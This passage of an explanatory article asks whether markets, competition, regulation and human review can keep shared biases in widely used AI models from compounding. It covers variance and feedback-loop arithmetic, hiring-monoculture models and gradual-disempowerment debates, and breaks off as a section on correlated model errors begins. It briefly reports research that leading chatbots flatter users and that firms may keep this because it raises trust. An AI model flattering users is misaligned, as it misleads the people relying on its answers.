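# Corrective forces that might keep correlated AI biases from compounding

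## What a shared AI bias is and what it takes to correct one

A shared AI bias is a systematic error that many people or institutions make in the same direction because they rely on the same AI model or on similar ones. Lenders use such models to score borrowers and employers use them to rank job applicants, so one flaw can affect thousands of decisions. Researchers call it a monoculture when most decisions of one kind rest on one model or on very similar ones, by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop. The opposite is a polyculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that when decision-makers converge on one algorithm, their decisions can get worse collectively, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone.

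A corrective force is any process that shrinks a shared bias after it appears, whether or not anyone designed it to. Markets, rival providers, user complaints, retraining and institutional rules all put some pressure on mistakes. Some people expect these forces to keep shared biases small, while others expect the forces to weaken because the traders, experts and evaluators who would do the correcting now consult similar models.

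### Bias and noise

Suppose twenty lenders assess the same freelance translator, whose true chance of defaulting on a loan is 5%. If each lender has its own loan officer, the estimates might be 2% at one, 9% at another and 6% at a third, depending on each officer's training, mood and last bad loan. This variation is noise, which is error that differs from one judgment to the next. Averaging many independent judgments cancels it out. The variation also gives the translator some room to shop around for a lower estimate. Now suppose all twenty lenders buy the same scoring model, which overestimates the risk of lending to people with irregular income. Every lender now gets an estimate of 9%. This is bias, which is error in the same direction each time. Averaging the twenty estimates still gives 9%, and the model will overestimate the next freelancer's risk too.

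In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defines bias as the average of the error and noise as its variability. He says elsewhere that total error is bias squared plus noise squared, so the two do equal damage to accuracy. But bias is more predictable. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, compares a biased team to marksmen whose shots all cluster off the bull's-eye. An onlooker could bet on where their next shot will land, which is impossible with pure noise. Someone could therefore, in principle, find and exploit a bias.

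A standard formula gives the limit on what averaging can do. Take N judgments of the same case. Let σ² be the variance of each judgment's error and ρ the average correlation between the errors of any two judges. The variance of the average contains N terms of size σ² and N(N−1) terms of size ρσ², all divided by N², which simplifies to

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N].

With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.3 and N = 1,000, the variance of the average is about 0.301. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.001. The thousand judgments carry about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and adding another million would barely help, because only the second term shrinks as N grows. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls the first term a floor and tests it with AI traders in a simulated market. Averaging also doesn't remove any constant bias that all the judges share, so the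 error from that bias adds to the floor.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much averaging reduces error. They put 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, to 15 language models and collected about 2.5 million answers. Combining thirty answers from one model cut the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question. Three rounds of debate among copies of a model reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but did not reduce their shared error. Most of these models were small, and taking thirty answers from one model is the most extreme form of monoculture. Errors were less strongly correlated between different models, though still far from independent.

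Human judges are not independent either. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), who think critics overstate the case against monoculture, point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. A fair comparison is between the ρ of the models and the ρ of the people they replace, which we can't assume is zero.

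### Biases that persist and biases that compound

The variance formula describes a single round of decisions. A bias can also carry over from one round to the next, and then it matters a lot whether it only persists or also grows.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the difference between a bias that compounds and one that only persists. In its example, a collection of photographs of female healthcare workers has twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A tagging model that always picks the likelier label will tag every new photograph "nurse". Users post those tags online, the next model learns from them, and the bias compounds as the share of "nurse" labels grows each time. A model that instead assigns "nurse" two times out of three keeps the original proportion, so the bias persists without growing.

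A simple recursion puts this in numbers. It is only an illustration, with values chosen for convenience and not estimated from data:

next bias = (1 + g − c) × current bias + s

Here g is amplification, the fraction by which the bias grows each round as outputs feed back into inputs. Correction, c, is the fraction of the bias removed each round, and s is the new bias added each round, for instance by a flaw in a new model. As long as c is larger than g, the bias settles at s/(c − g), where correction removes as much bias each round as amplification and new bias add. The table starts from zero bias, with s = 1 and g = 0.10.

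| Correction c | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 9.1 | 31.8 | 43.4 | 50 |
| 0.08 | 10.9 | 84.6 | 312.2 | grows without limit |

Corrective forces can be present and still fail to contain a bias. In the bottom row they remove 8% of the bias every round, and an observer who looked for them would find them, but amplification adds bias faster. Weakening the correction also has a disproportionate effect. Cutting c from 0.30 to 0.12 makes the final bias ten times larger, and cutting it by a further 0.04 means the bias never levels off. This is hard to detect early, because after ten rounds the bias is 9.1 in the second row and 10.9 in the third, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

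*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) has some of the clearest evidence on whether g is above zero in real life. In the study, 50 people saw arrays of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but people said "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time. New participants said "sad" 49.9% of the time at first, 56.3% while working alongside the network, and 61.4% by the last block of trials. People who learned from other people's answers showed no such increase.

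The size of the effect depended on how noisy the training data were. The network reproduced a 3% bias when trained on accurate labels with a 3% tilt, but called every array sad when trained on random labels with the same tilt. So g is not a fixed property of AI systems. In the same study, people who worked with an accurate AI judged better than before. The main experiment covered only one turn of the loop, on a deliberately ambiguous task.

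Results over repeated rounds of training are more mixed. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a very small language model for five rounds on biographies it had written itself, and tracked how unevenly it recognised the professions of men and women. When each biography began with some human-written text, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When the model worked from a few human examples instead, the score rose to 18.8 by the second round and then fell back to 13.5. Over the same rounds, the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text, kept improving, so perplexity alone would not have revealed the problem. The model's score on a general knowledge test did fall, from 42 to 32 in the first setting.

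The threshold in the recursion is partly a product of its form, and other models of the process have no threshold. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse a simple statistical model that retrains on a growing mix of real and generated data without telling them apart. Its estimates eventually reach the truth with any fixed share of real data above zero. But convergence slows once more than half of each new batch is generated, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the real share shrinks. The result seems milder mainly because their model samples faithfully from what it has learned, so g is in effect zero.

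Taori and Hashimoto show that if each new model adds at most δ of bias beyond its training data, and each round brings in m human-made examples and k machine-made ones, the total amplification never exceeds δ(m+k)/m. This limit is 2δ when half the new data comes from humans and 10δ when a tenth does. The bias stays finite, but its limit rises steeply as the human share falls.

### Four requirements of a correction

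None of this explains what makes c large or small for a given corrective force. A correction needs an independent signal, an incentive to act on it, the means to act at sufficient scale, and a route by which the action reaches the source of the bias. These four requirements were compiled for this reference as a test of each corrective force. They are not an established list from the literature, although published arguments support each one.

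An independent signal is evidence about the truth whose errors the model under scrutiny does not share. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for one with an invented citation, which can have authors, a title, a journal and a year, exactly like a real one. Readers who have only the citing paper cannot tell the two apart, however many of them there are, so someone has to search the literature. The paper also mentions a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The fabrication came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

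New evidence is not always independent. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove that if new human data keep having a fixed bias, a model that retrains on them ends up with that bias. It approaches the truth only if someone corrects the new data or the bias in the data fades by itself.

Someone must also gain by acting on the signal. A lender that discovers how reliable freelancers are can offer them better rates and still make money, and Hedden and Raghavan expect employers to look for overlooked candidates for much the same reason. But companies can also gain from keeping a bias, as with flattery. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites work by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* (2026), who found that flattering answers are common across leading models and increase users' trust in the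 model and preference for it. A company that tunes its model to user ratings would then have a commercial reason to leave the flattery in place.

Those who notice a shared bias often lack the means to correct it. If the lender that spotted the mistake has capital for 500 loans, it can help only 500 of the thousands of freelancers the shared model has misjudged. Building a separate model also takes money for data and staff. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) attributes monoculture partly to how few decision-makers can afford their own systems, and cites one résumé-screening service used by over 60% of Fortune 100 companies.

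Finally, the lender's success may not change the other nineteen lenders' scores. Unless losing business pushes them to complain to the vendor or replace the model, the correction affects only one lender's loans and the source of the bias remains. A monoculture may do better on this requirement. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination in hiring is easier to detect and remove when outcomes trace back to one algorithm's ranking than when they emerge from many interacting algorithms. One repair would then reach every user of the model at once. But a monoculture also leaves fewer outside judgments to compare against, which can make it harder to notice that a repair is needed.

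If one of the four requirements is missing, the other three cannot make up for it, however strong they are. Hedden and Raghavan describe a hiring platform on which the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a candidate. The platform treats this as a sign of low quality and stops showing the profile. The recruiters want good candidates and have the budget to hire them, and the platform could change its ranking overnight. But nobody hires the candidate, so no evidence of the mistake appears.

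## The case that ordinary corrections will be enough

People who expect shared AI biases to stay small usually start by comparing a flawed model with the alternative, a crowd of flawed people. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people's errors are correlated too.

Whether averaging many loan officers' estimates gives less error variance than a shared scoring model depends heavily on how correlated the officers' errors are. Suppose, for illustration, that the officers' errors have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.3, while the model's errors have a variance of 1. By the variance formula, the average of twenty officers' estimates has a variance of 1.34, which is worse than the model's. If the officers' errors were independent, the variance would be 0.2, which is much better than the model's. In practice, a borrower also deals with one officer at a time and doesn't get the average of twenty.

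A model can outperform the humans it replaces and still have a bias that grows. People who think ordinary corrections will be enough point to several mechanisms that would shrink the bias. For each mechanism, they assume that some of the four requirements are met.

### Markets and rival providers

The economist Milton Friedman made the argument from markets in his 1953 essay "The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates", and The Market Monetarist's *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3* summarises it. Speculators who see that a currency is undervalued buy it, which pushes its price up towards its true value. Those who buy when it is overvalued and sell when it is undervalued lose money and eventually leave the market.

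Suppose a currency worth 100 keeps swinging between 90 and 110, and two speculators start with equal capital. One always buys at 90 and sells at 110, and the other buys at 110 and sells at 90. After five swings, the first has 2.7 times her starting capital and the second has 37% of his. The share of their combined money that pushes the price towards 100 has risen from 50% to 88% without either of them learning anything.

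Economists in the efficient-markets tradition extend this reasoning to prices in general, arguing that a price reflects the available information because anyone who spotted a gap would trade on it until it closed. If most traders' AI models undervalue a company, a trader with a better estimate can buy its shares cheaply and profit at the expense of those whose models led them to sell. That profit is her incentive to trade, and her trades push the price toward the company's true value. But the argument depends on someone having an independent signal of that value and enough capital to hold out until the price turns.

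Competent speculators may not be enough, though. Ljungqvist's *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation* gives an example in which shocks to the growth of the money supply persist, and speculators make the exchange rate more volatile by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones. In a second example the shocks are temporary and Friedman's claim holds, because speculators buy a weak currency expecting it to recover.

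Friedman did not think that all prices adjust like this. In a passage from his essay that the blog Interfluidity quotes, he contrasts exchange rates, which move unless governments freeze them, with prices inside a country, which he calls "highly inflexible". Many decisions that people make with AI, such as whom to interview, have no traded price. In these cases the optimists rely on competition between firms.

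Hedden and Raghavan expect firms to pursue good candidates whom a shared algorithm overlooks. They conclude that a monoculture that survives this competition must be accurate enough that a newcomer could gain little by doing better. They support this with a theorem about firms that choose freely from a menu of ranking methods, some shared and some independent. When each firm chooses what suits it best, the total benefit is at least half of the best possible total. That is a low guarantee, but they add that the loss can be much smaller outside unusual cases. Firms still need some way to find out that the overlooked candidates were good.

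The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, looks at competition in the self-driving car industry. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry on safety. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes. But their comparison covers only four companies, and a regulator revoked Cruise's licence, so it supports a mixture of markets and regulation better than markets alone. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want regulation to fill the gaps that market forces leave.

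Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample, where market forces arguably failed to align revenue with the public good. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference between cars and social media partly by how easily people can trace harm to the product. People can often trace a crash to the car, while researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms affect people. The harm to a freelancer who pays too much interest because of a biased credit model is closer to the social media case, because nothing visibly goes wrong.

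### One model to watch and to repair

A widely used model also has more people who might notice its flaws. Suppose each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing and reporting a particular flaw. With a thousand independent users, the chance that at least one reports it is about 1%. With a million, it is over 99.99%. But if nobody can see the flaw from their own dealings with the model, the chance is zero however many users there are.

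Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave the answer away in testing but not in real use. Hospitals could discover the failure because they learned which patients had sepsis whether or not the tool had flagged them. Wide use gave less warning about chatbots that flatter their users. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some harmful effects of this flattery surprised most observers.

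A small example shows why Hedden and Raghavan expect discrimination to be easier to trace under a single model. Suppose two firms each hire one person from three candidates. Firm 1 ranks them A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 hires first, it takes A, Firm 2 takes C, and B is left without a job. If Firm 2 hires first, it takes A, Firm 1 takes B, and C is left without a job. An investigator who wants to know why B is unemployed has to examine both rankings and the order in which the firms hired. With one shared ranking, the person left out is the one ranked last, and the investigator knows which algorithm to examine.

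This argument is theoretical, and Hedden and Raghavan claim only that a monoculture "might" help. The argument assumes that investigators can access the model and have independent evidence of what its rankings should have been. They also need to know which group to check. An investigator might routinely compare men with women, but would have no obvious reason to compare people who have regular incomes with people who have irregular ones.

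A single model has a greater advantage once someone has found a bias. A company whose thousand managers underrate applicants with foreign accents has to change a thousand people's habits, and newly hired managers may bring the same habit with them, whereas a vendor has to repair a shared model only once. Of the arguments for the optimistic view, this one best meets the fourth requirement, a route to the source. But it assumes that the first two are met, since the vendor must learn of the bias and have a reason to remove it. Bad changes also reach everyone, including a repair that introduces a new bias. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are optimistic about much else, warn against relying on a few models for a similar reason, citing the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

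### Who goes without under a single model

Critics of monoculture often worry about systemic exclusion, in which the same people are shut out everywhere. In a case Hedden and Raghavan recount, one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Their main reply is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers rank people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether employers share one ranking or use separate ones. Under a monoculture the firms work down the same list, so the runner-up at one firm is the first choice at the next. With three candidates and two firms, a given candidate is left out in two of the six possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible combinations of separate rankings, so the chance is one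 third in both cases.

A critic might answer that a single algorithm could rank a whole ethnic group last, while 90 separate algorithms are unlikely to share that bias. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can also miss out without being ranked last by any algorithm. Someone whom all 90 rank second could still be unemployed if each firm has a different first choice. Whether a monoculture puts a group at greater risk therefore depends on the algorithms available. If each has an extreme bias against some group, a monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while a polyculture may not. If none does, a monoculture won't exclude any group entirely, but a polyculture still could.

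They give a similar answer to the worry that a monoculture would leave the same people unemployed year after year, which is that this can also happen when firms rank candidates differently. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, and each hires one. A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is unemployed again. Under a single ranking, a change in who is at the bottom always changes who goes without a job.

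This argument makes shared bias look less harmful, but it doesn't describe a corrective force. A biased ranking still gives jobs to the wrong people, and it would not have helped Behm that the same number of applicants lost out. The argument also depends on a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending because creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend. But a lender that wrongly turns down a freelancer may lend less, and if all twenty lenders use the same score and cut-off, she gets no loan and nobody else necessarily benefits. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice, which have different structures, to future work.

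Hedden and Raghavan concede that two objections about information have some force. The first is that many independent judgments can identify good candidates better than one. They discuss a model by Peng and Garg in which the chance that firms hire only the best candidates approaches 100% as the number of independent algorithms grows, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Hedden and Raghavan reply that real algorithms are not independent, that firms can choose whether to join a monoculture, and that one system could in principle combine many algorithms.

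They find the second objection, that a monoculture explores too little, perhaps the most compelling. One example is the candidate whom the first few recruiters scrolled past. The paper models the problem as people choosing one after another between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks whichever option has the better record so far, so an unlucky start can make everyone abandon the better option. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to all make the same early mistake. In simulations of 1,000 choices, more groups meant fewer failures to identify the better option, and the paper proves that the same holds in general over long enough periods.

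Hiring forces some exploration, because two firms can't employ the same person at once. Yet when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, firms that started with separate information still did better than firms that started with the same information. They expect the problem to be smaller in practice, since large platforms deliberately test uncertain options and some users ignore recommendations. But conceding the problem also weakens their argument from competition, which depends on some firm trying the candidates that the others have passed over.

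### Institutions that have coped before

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, as they did with electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to benefit from electric power because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. When a technology causes a visible failure, institutions respond. The Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it.

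Slow adoption gives a correction time to work before many decisions depend on the model. Slow adoption is less reassuring about monoculture, because old models can be shared too. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. If every lender bought the same simple model, they would all share its bias.

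Adaptation has also been costly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how software companies responded to internet worms by paying people to report flaws, testing code automatically and issuing better patches. Before that, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They say such improvements "require investment and planning", and call the US government's record on them underwhelming. People also notice worms because they break things, while biased scores may never cause a visible failure. *AI as Normal Technology* lists the entrenchment of bias among the risks that matter more if AI turns out to be a normal technology, so its optimism does not imply that biases will correct themselves.

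*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a related case for courts, arguing that judges should adapt general laws to new technology one case at a time, because lawmakers are bad at predicting technology and early rules invite biased enforcement and capture by the industries they govern. Courts can sometimes correct a bias by ordering changes, but they depend on a plaintiff who knows that a decision harmed her and can afford to sue.

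Some optimists extend the argument to AI that runs whole organisations. They are replying to the gradual disempowerment thesis, which holds that people could slowly lose control of companies and governments as AI takes over their work, without any sudden revolt. The optimists argue that people will have their own AI advisers, which will make it obvious if some organisations drift away from what their owners or citizens want, and that everyone else can then stop the drift through the courts or other means. Shareholders and voters also have a selfish reason to act, since they would otherwise lose power.

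Opponents answer that a company that waits for people to consider advice will lose to one that lets AI decide immediately, and that leaders already ignore good advisers. The case for advisers also depends on their being trustworthy and seeing what the organisation's own AI has missed. If both run on the same model, the adviser may make the mistake it is supposed to catch.

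## The case that corrections weaken when everyone relies on similar models

The worry about AI advisers extends to anyone who might catch a model's mistake. An auditor, a rival lender or a doctor giving a second opinion can correct a shared error only by judging the matter independently, and any of them may now ask a model first. The pessimistic argument has four premises:

- Models that different organisations use make many of the same mistakes, in the same direction.
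- The people and systems that would catch those mistakes consult the same models or similar ones.
- A check that shares a model's mistake cannot reveal it.
- Each organisation gains by adopting the shared model, so reliance spreads even while the checks weaken.

If all four hold, correction weakens as reliance grows, while amplification stays the same or rises. A bias that once levelled off could then start to compound.

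A check that shares a mistake cannot reveal it, because the check is not an independent signal. That point is conceptual, but whether models share mistakes and whether the checkers consult them are empirical questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), for example, tests whether AI models' forecasting errors pass into human forecasts on Metaculus, a platform whose questions eventually get a definite answer. The premise about adoption is partly conceptual. A theorem shows that firms can have a reason to adopt a shared model that leaves them all worse off, but only evidence can show whether real firms are in that position.

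The premises can also be partly true. Suppose that corrections remove 30% of a bias each round when every checker judges independently. If a share u of the checkers defer to a model, and that model repeats a fraction r of the mistakes, the correction falls to

c = 0.30 × (1 − u × r).

With amplification of 0.10 and one unit of new bias per round, as before, the bias settles at 5 if no checkers defer to a model. If 90% of them defer to a model that repeats half of the mistakes, c is 0.165 and the bias settles at about 15. If the model repeats nine tenths of the mistakes, c is 0.057, which is less than the amplification, and the bias grows without limit. So the same level of deference could be tolerable or disastrous, depending on how similar the models' mistakes are.

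### Why firms might adopt a model that leaves them worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking. The evaluators make independent mistakes, but firms that use the algorithm get identical rankings. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

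In an invented example of what can go wrong, Ana would be worth 10 to either firm, Ben 2 and Cleo 0. The correct ranking is Ana, Ben, Cleo, and a mistaken one is Ben, Cleo, Ana. Each firm's evaluator makes this mistake 20% of the time, and the algorithm makes it 8% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, its mistake leads one to hire Ben and the other Cleo, so Ana goes without a job 8% of the time. If each uses its own evaluator, Ana goes without a job only when both evaluators overlook her, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The firms together lose 10 whenever they both miss Ana, so their expected total is 11.6 with separate evaluators and 11.2 with the shared algorithm.

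But neither firm has a reason to keep its evaluator. The table gives the value one firm can expect from its hire, averaged over hiring first and second.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 5.80 | 5.44 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.40 | 5.60 |

In the right-hand column, a firm that uses the algorithm expects 0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 2 = 9.36 if it hires first. If it hires second, it gets Ben when the algorithm is right and Cleo when it is wrong, so it expects 1.84. The average is 5.60. With its own evaluator, it would expect 8.40 from hiring first and 2.48 from hiring second, an average of 5.44. The algorithm is better for a firm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and each gets 5.60, when each could have had 5.80.

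In this example, the problem arises only if the algorithm's error rate is between 4% and 10%. Below 4%, one shared ranking is better than two independent ones. Above 10%, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm does better with its own evaluator, so there is still a second, independent evaluation without anyone planning it. Improving the algorithm could therefore cause the problem or end it, depending on how much it improves.

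Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, whatever the evaluators' accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this problem, if certain conditions hold. The evaluators' rankings and the algorithm's must belong to one family with an adjustable accuracy. As accuracy rises, the ranking must approach the true order, and its top choice among any remaining candidates must not get worse on average. Two further conditions concern the firm that hires second:

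- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking must be better on average than the second choice in that ranking. This makes a fresh ranking worth having.
- The second firm must do better, on average, when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well by using it too or by keeping its own evaluator. A firm that keeps its own evaluator would do better if its rival did the same, because the rival would then be less accurate. Both firms would therefore do better if both used their own evaluators than if both used the algorithm. Making the algorithm slightly more accurate gives each firm a definite reason to adopt it but shrinks that difference only a little, so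 both would still do better with their own evaluators.

Some standard ranking models meet these conditions and others don't. The Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order, always meets them. So do models that rank three candidates by scores with Gaussian or Laplacian noise. But with 15 candidates and Laplacian noise, the second firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by getting an equally accurate independent one. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place by a weighted lottery among the remaining candidates, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

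Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate modest losses, about 4% in one example with three candidates. In another, with three firms, each gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They suggest that such harm might be hard to notice because no sudden failure draws attention to it. A firm in the invented example could compare its results with and without the algorithm, find 5.60 against 5.44, and correctly conclude that the algorithm helps it, without ever seeing the 5.80.

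In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) generalise the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They prove that firms choosing for themselves get at least half of the best possible total, the same guarantee that supports Hedden and Raghavan's optimism, and that no better guarantee is possible. But the proof of the guarantee assumes that, whoever else is in the pool, a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A systematic bias against some candidates can violate this assumption.

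Kleinberg and colleagues allow the right order to be less likely than the wrong one, as long as it is at least 1 − δ times as likely. The best possible total can then be up to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times what the firms get. With δ = 0, the firms are guaranteed half of the best possible total, but with δ = 0.5 they are guaranteed only a fifth. If the rankings can be wrong in any way, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. These are worst cases, but they show that the guarantee is weaker when rankings are biased than when they are only noisy.

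Firms can adjust how they use a shared ranking. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) considers markets in which firms lose out by interviewing the same applicant, and finds that total welfare can improve greatly if they take this into account. They might spread their interviews further down the list, for instance. That deals with crowding, but the firms still wouldn't learn from it that the list has Ana in the wrong place.

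### Checks that depended on people taking part

Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms give up a second opinion because a better tool is available. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that whole societies could lose checks on their institutions in a similar way. They say that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work and thought to function. They consider the second reason more important, and hard to appreciate because nobody has seen what happens when institutions don't need people.

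States have needed their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend their rights. Police and soldiers could also refuse orders. To show what happens when this need weakens, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, since governments that depend less on taxes tend to be less responsive to citizens. They see a similar limit on harmful cultural practices, which tended to disappear when the communities that kept them lost out to others. If AI replaces people, these limits weaken without anyone deciding to remove them.

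Replacing people with models could weaken the correction of a shared bias. A loan officer who meets a freelancer can look at her bank statements, override her credit score or complain to a manager. The lender hired the officer to process loans and got these corrections at no extra cost. If it replaces the officer with a model, its accounts will show the saved salary but won't record that these corrections have stopped.

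Keeping human reviewers may not preserve the check they provide. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people will struggle to review an automated bureaucracy's decisions, and that any review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the problem could begin before AI fully replaces workers, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even though the people in those teams have handed over much of their judgment.

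Institutions can check one another. Governments regulate companies, for instance, and public opinion restrains governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also do harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both policy and culture. Relying on one institution to correct another can also weaken the one doing the correcting. If a government supports people who have lost their wages to AI, those people come to depend on it just as it stops depending on their taxes.

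The argument about losing human checks concerns institutions that no longer serve people, which is a different problem from institutions making mistakes. A lender that turns away reliable freelancers loses money, so it has a reason to fix the error even if nobody works there. The loss of human checks matters most for biases that cost the institution little or nothing, as when a benefits system wrongly rejects claimants who can't go elsewhere.

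### Objections to the lost-checks argument

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen expects cheap, decentralised AI with many human owners, and sees no good argument that enough AI systems would collude against people. The blogger thezvi replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people could lose power without any collusion, if owners who let their systems act autonomously outcompete those who don't. Models can also come to share a bias without collusion, because developers working independently can train on similar data and end up with the same error. Decentralisation would still help if separately built models made different mistakes.

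*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, objects that the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment thesis either depend on AI that doesn't do what people want or end with a few people holding power rather than everyone losing it. The notes argue that people would still own capital after wages disappeared, so they would still decide what sells. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. The harm would also build up slowly, which would give people time to understand it and respond.

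For shared biases, this last reply depends on how well people can see the harm. An app addict's suffering may be visible, but a borrower may never learn that they were overcharged.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows things down. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811–12, and recent strikes by writers demanding rules on AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. This makes protest and political conflict corrective forces too. But Jedlička adds that whether AI caused a layoff matters less than what the public blames for it. A powerful protest can therefore have the wrong target, and a bias that nobody has noticed is unlikely to provoke one.

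Agreement among models may not last. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which AI agents are the customers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. The agents start out in extreme agreement, but whether it lasts depends on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models. When a carrier fills up or raises its prices, customers have a reason to go elsewhere even if their opinion of it hasn't changed. Nothing similar limits how many people can rely on a credit score or a medical diagnosis.

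AI could also increase the amount of checking. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes that AI agents could continually replicate and re-evaluate scientific claims, if institutions rewarded this work and acted on the results. But the agents could miss an error shared across models if they make it too.

### Where the two cases disagree

Much of the disagreement between the optimists and the pessimists comes down to nine factual questions:

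1. How often do models from competing providers make the same mistake on the same case?
2. Can a trader who spots a shared mistake in a price hold out long enough to profit from it?
3. Does anyone still gain by paying for an independent opinion once an accurate shared one is cheap?
4. How soon do outcomes show that a decision was wrong, if they ever do?
5. Do people who profit from a shared flaw help to remove it, or do they have a reason to keep it going?
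6. How long did professions such as medicine and science take to abandon shared errors before they had AI?
7. When one AI model grades another, does it catch the errors they have in common or approve them?
8. Does retraining on new data and users' feedback remove a shared bias or entrench it?
9. Can organisations restore independent judgment by deliberately using different models, and what does that cost them?

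## Do models from competing providers make different mistakes?

A second AI provider can help correct a shared bias. A customer who runs both providers' models on the same case may see them disagree and look more closely, and a provider whose model is worse may lose business until it fixes the fault. Both corrections depend on the second model being right where the first is wrong. The previous section used r for the fraction of mistakes that a checker's model repeats. When r is lower between rival providers, competition produces more independent signals as a by-product.

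### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 language models using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the model-sharing site HuggingFace, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042. For the third dataset, 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

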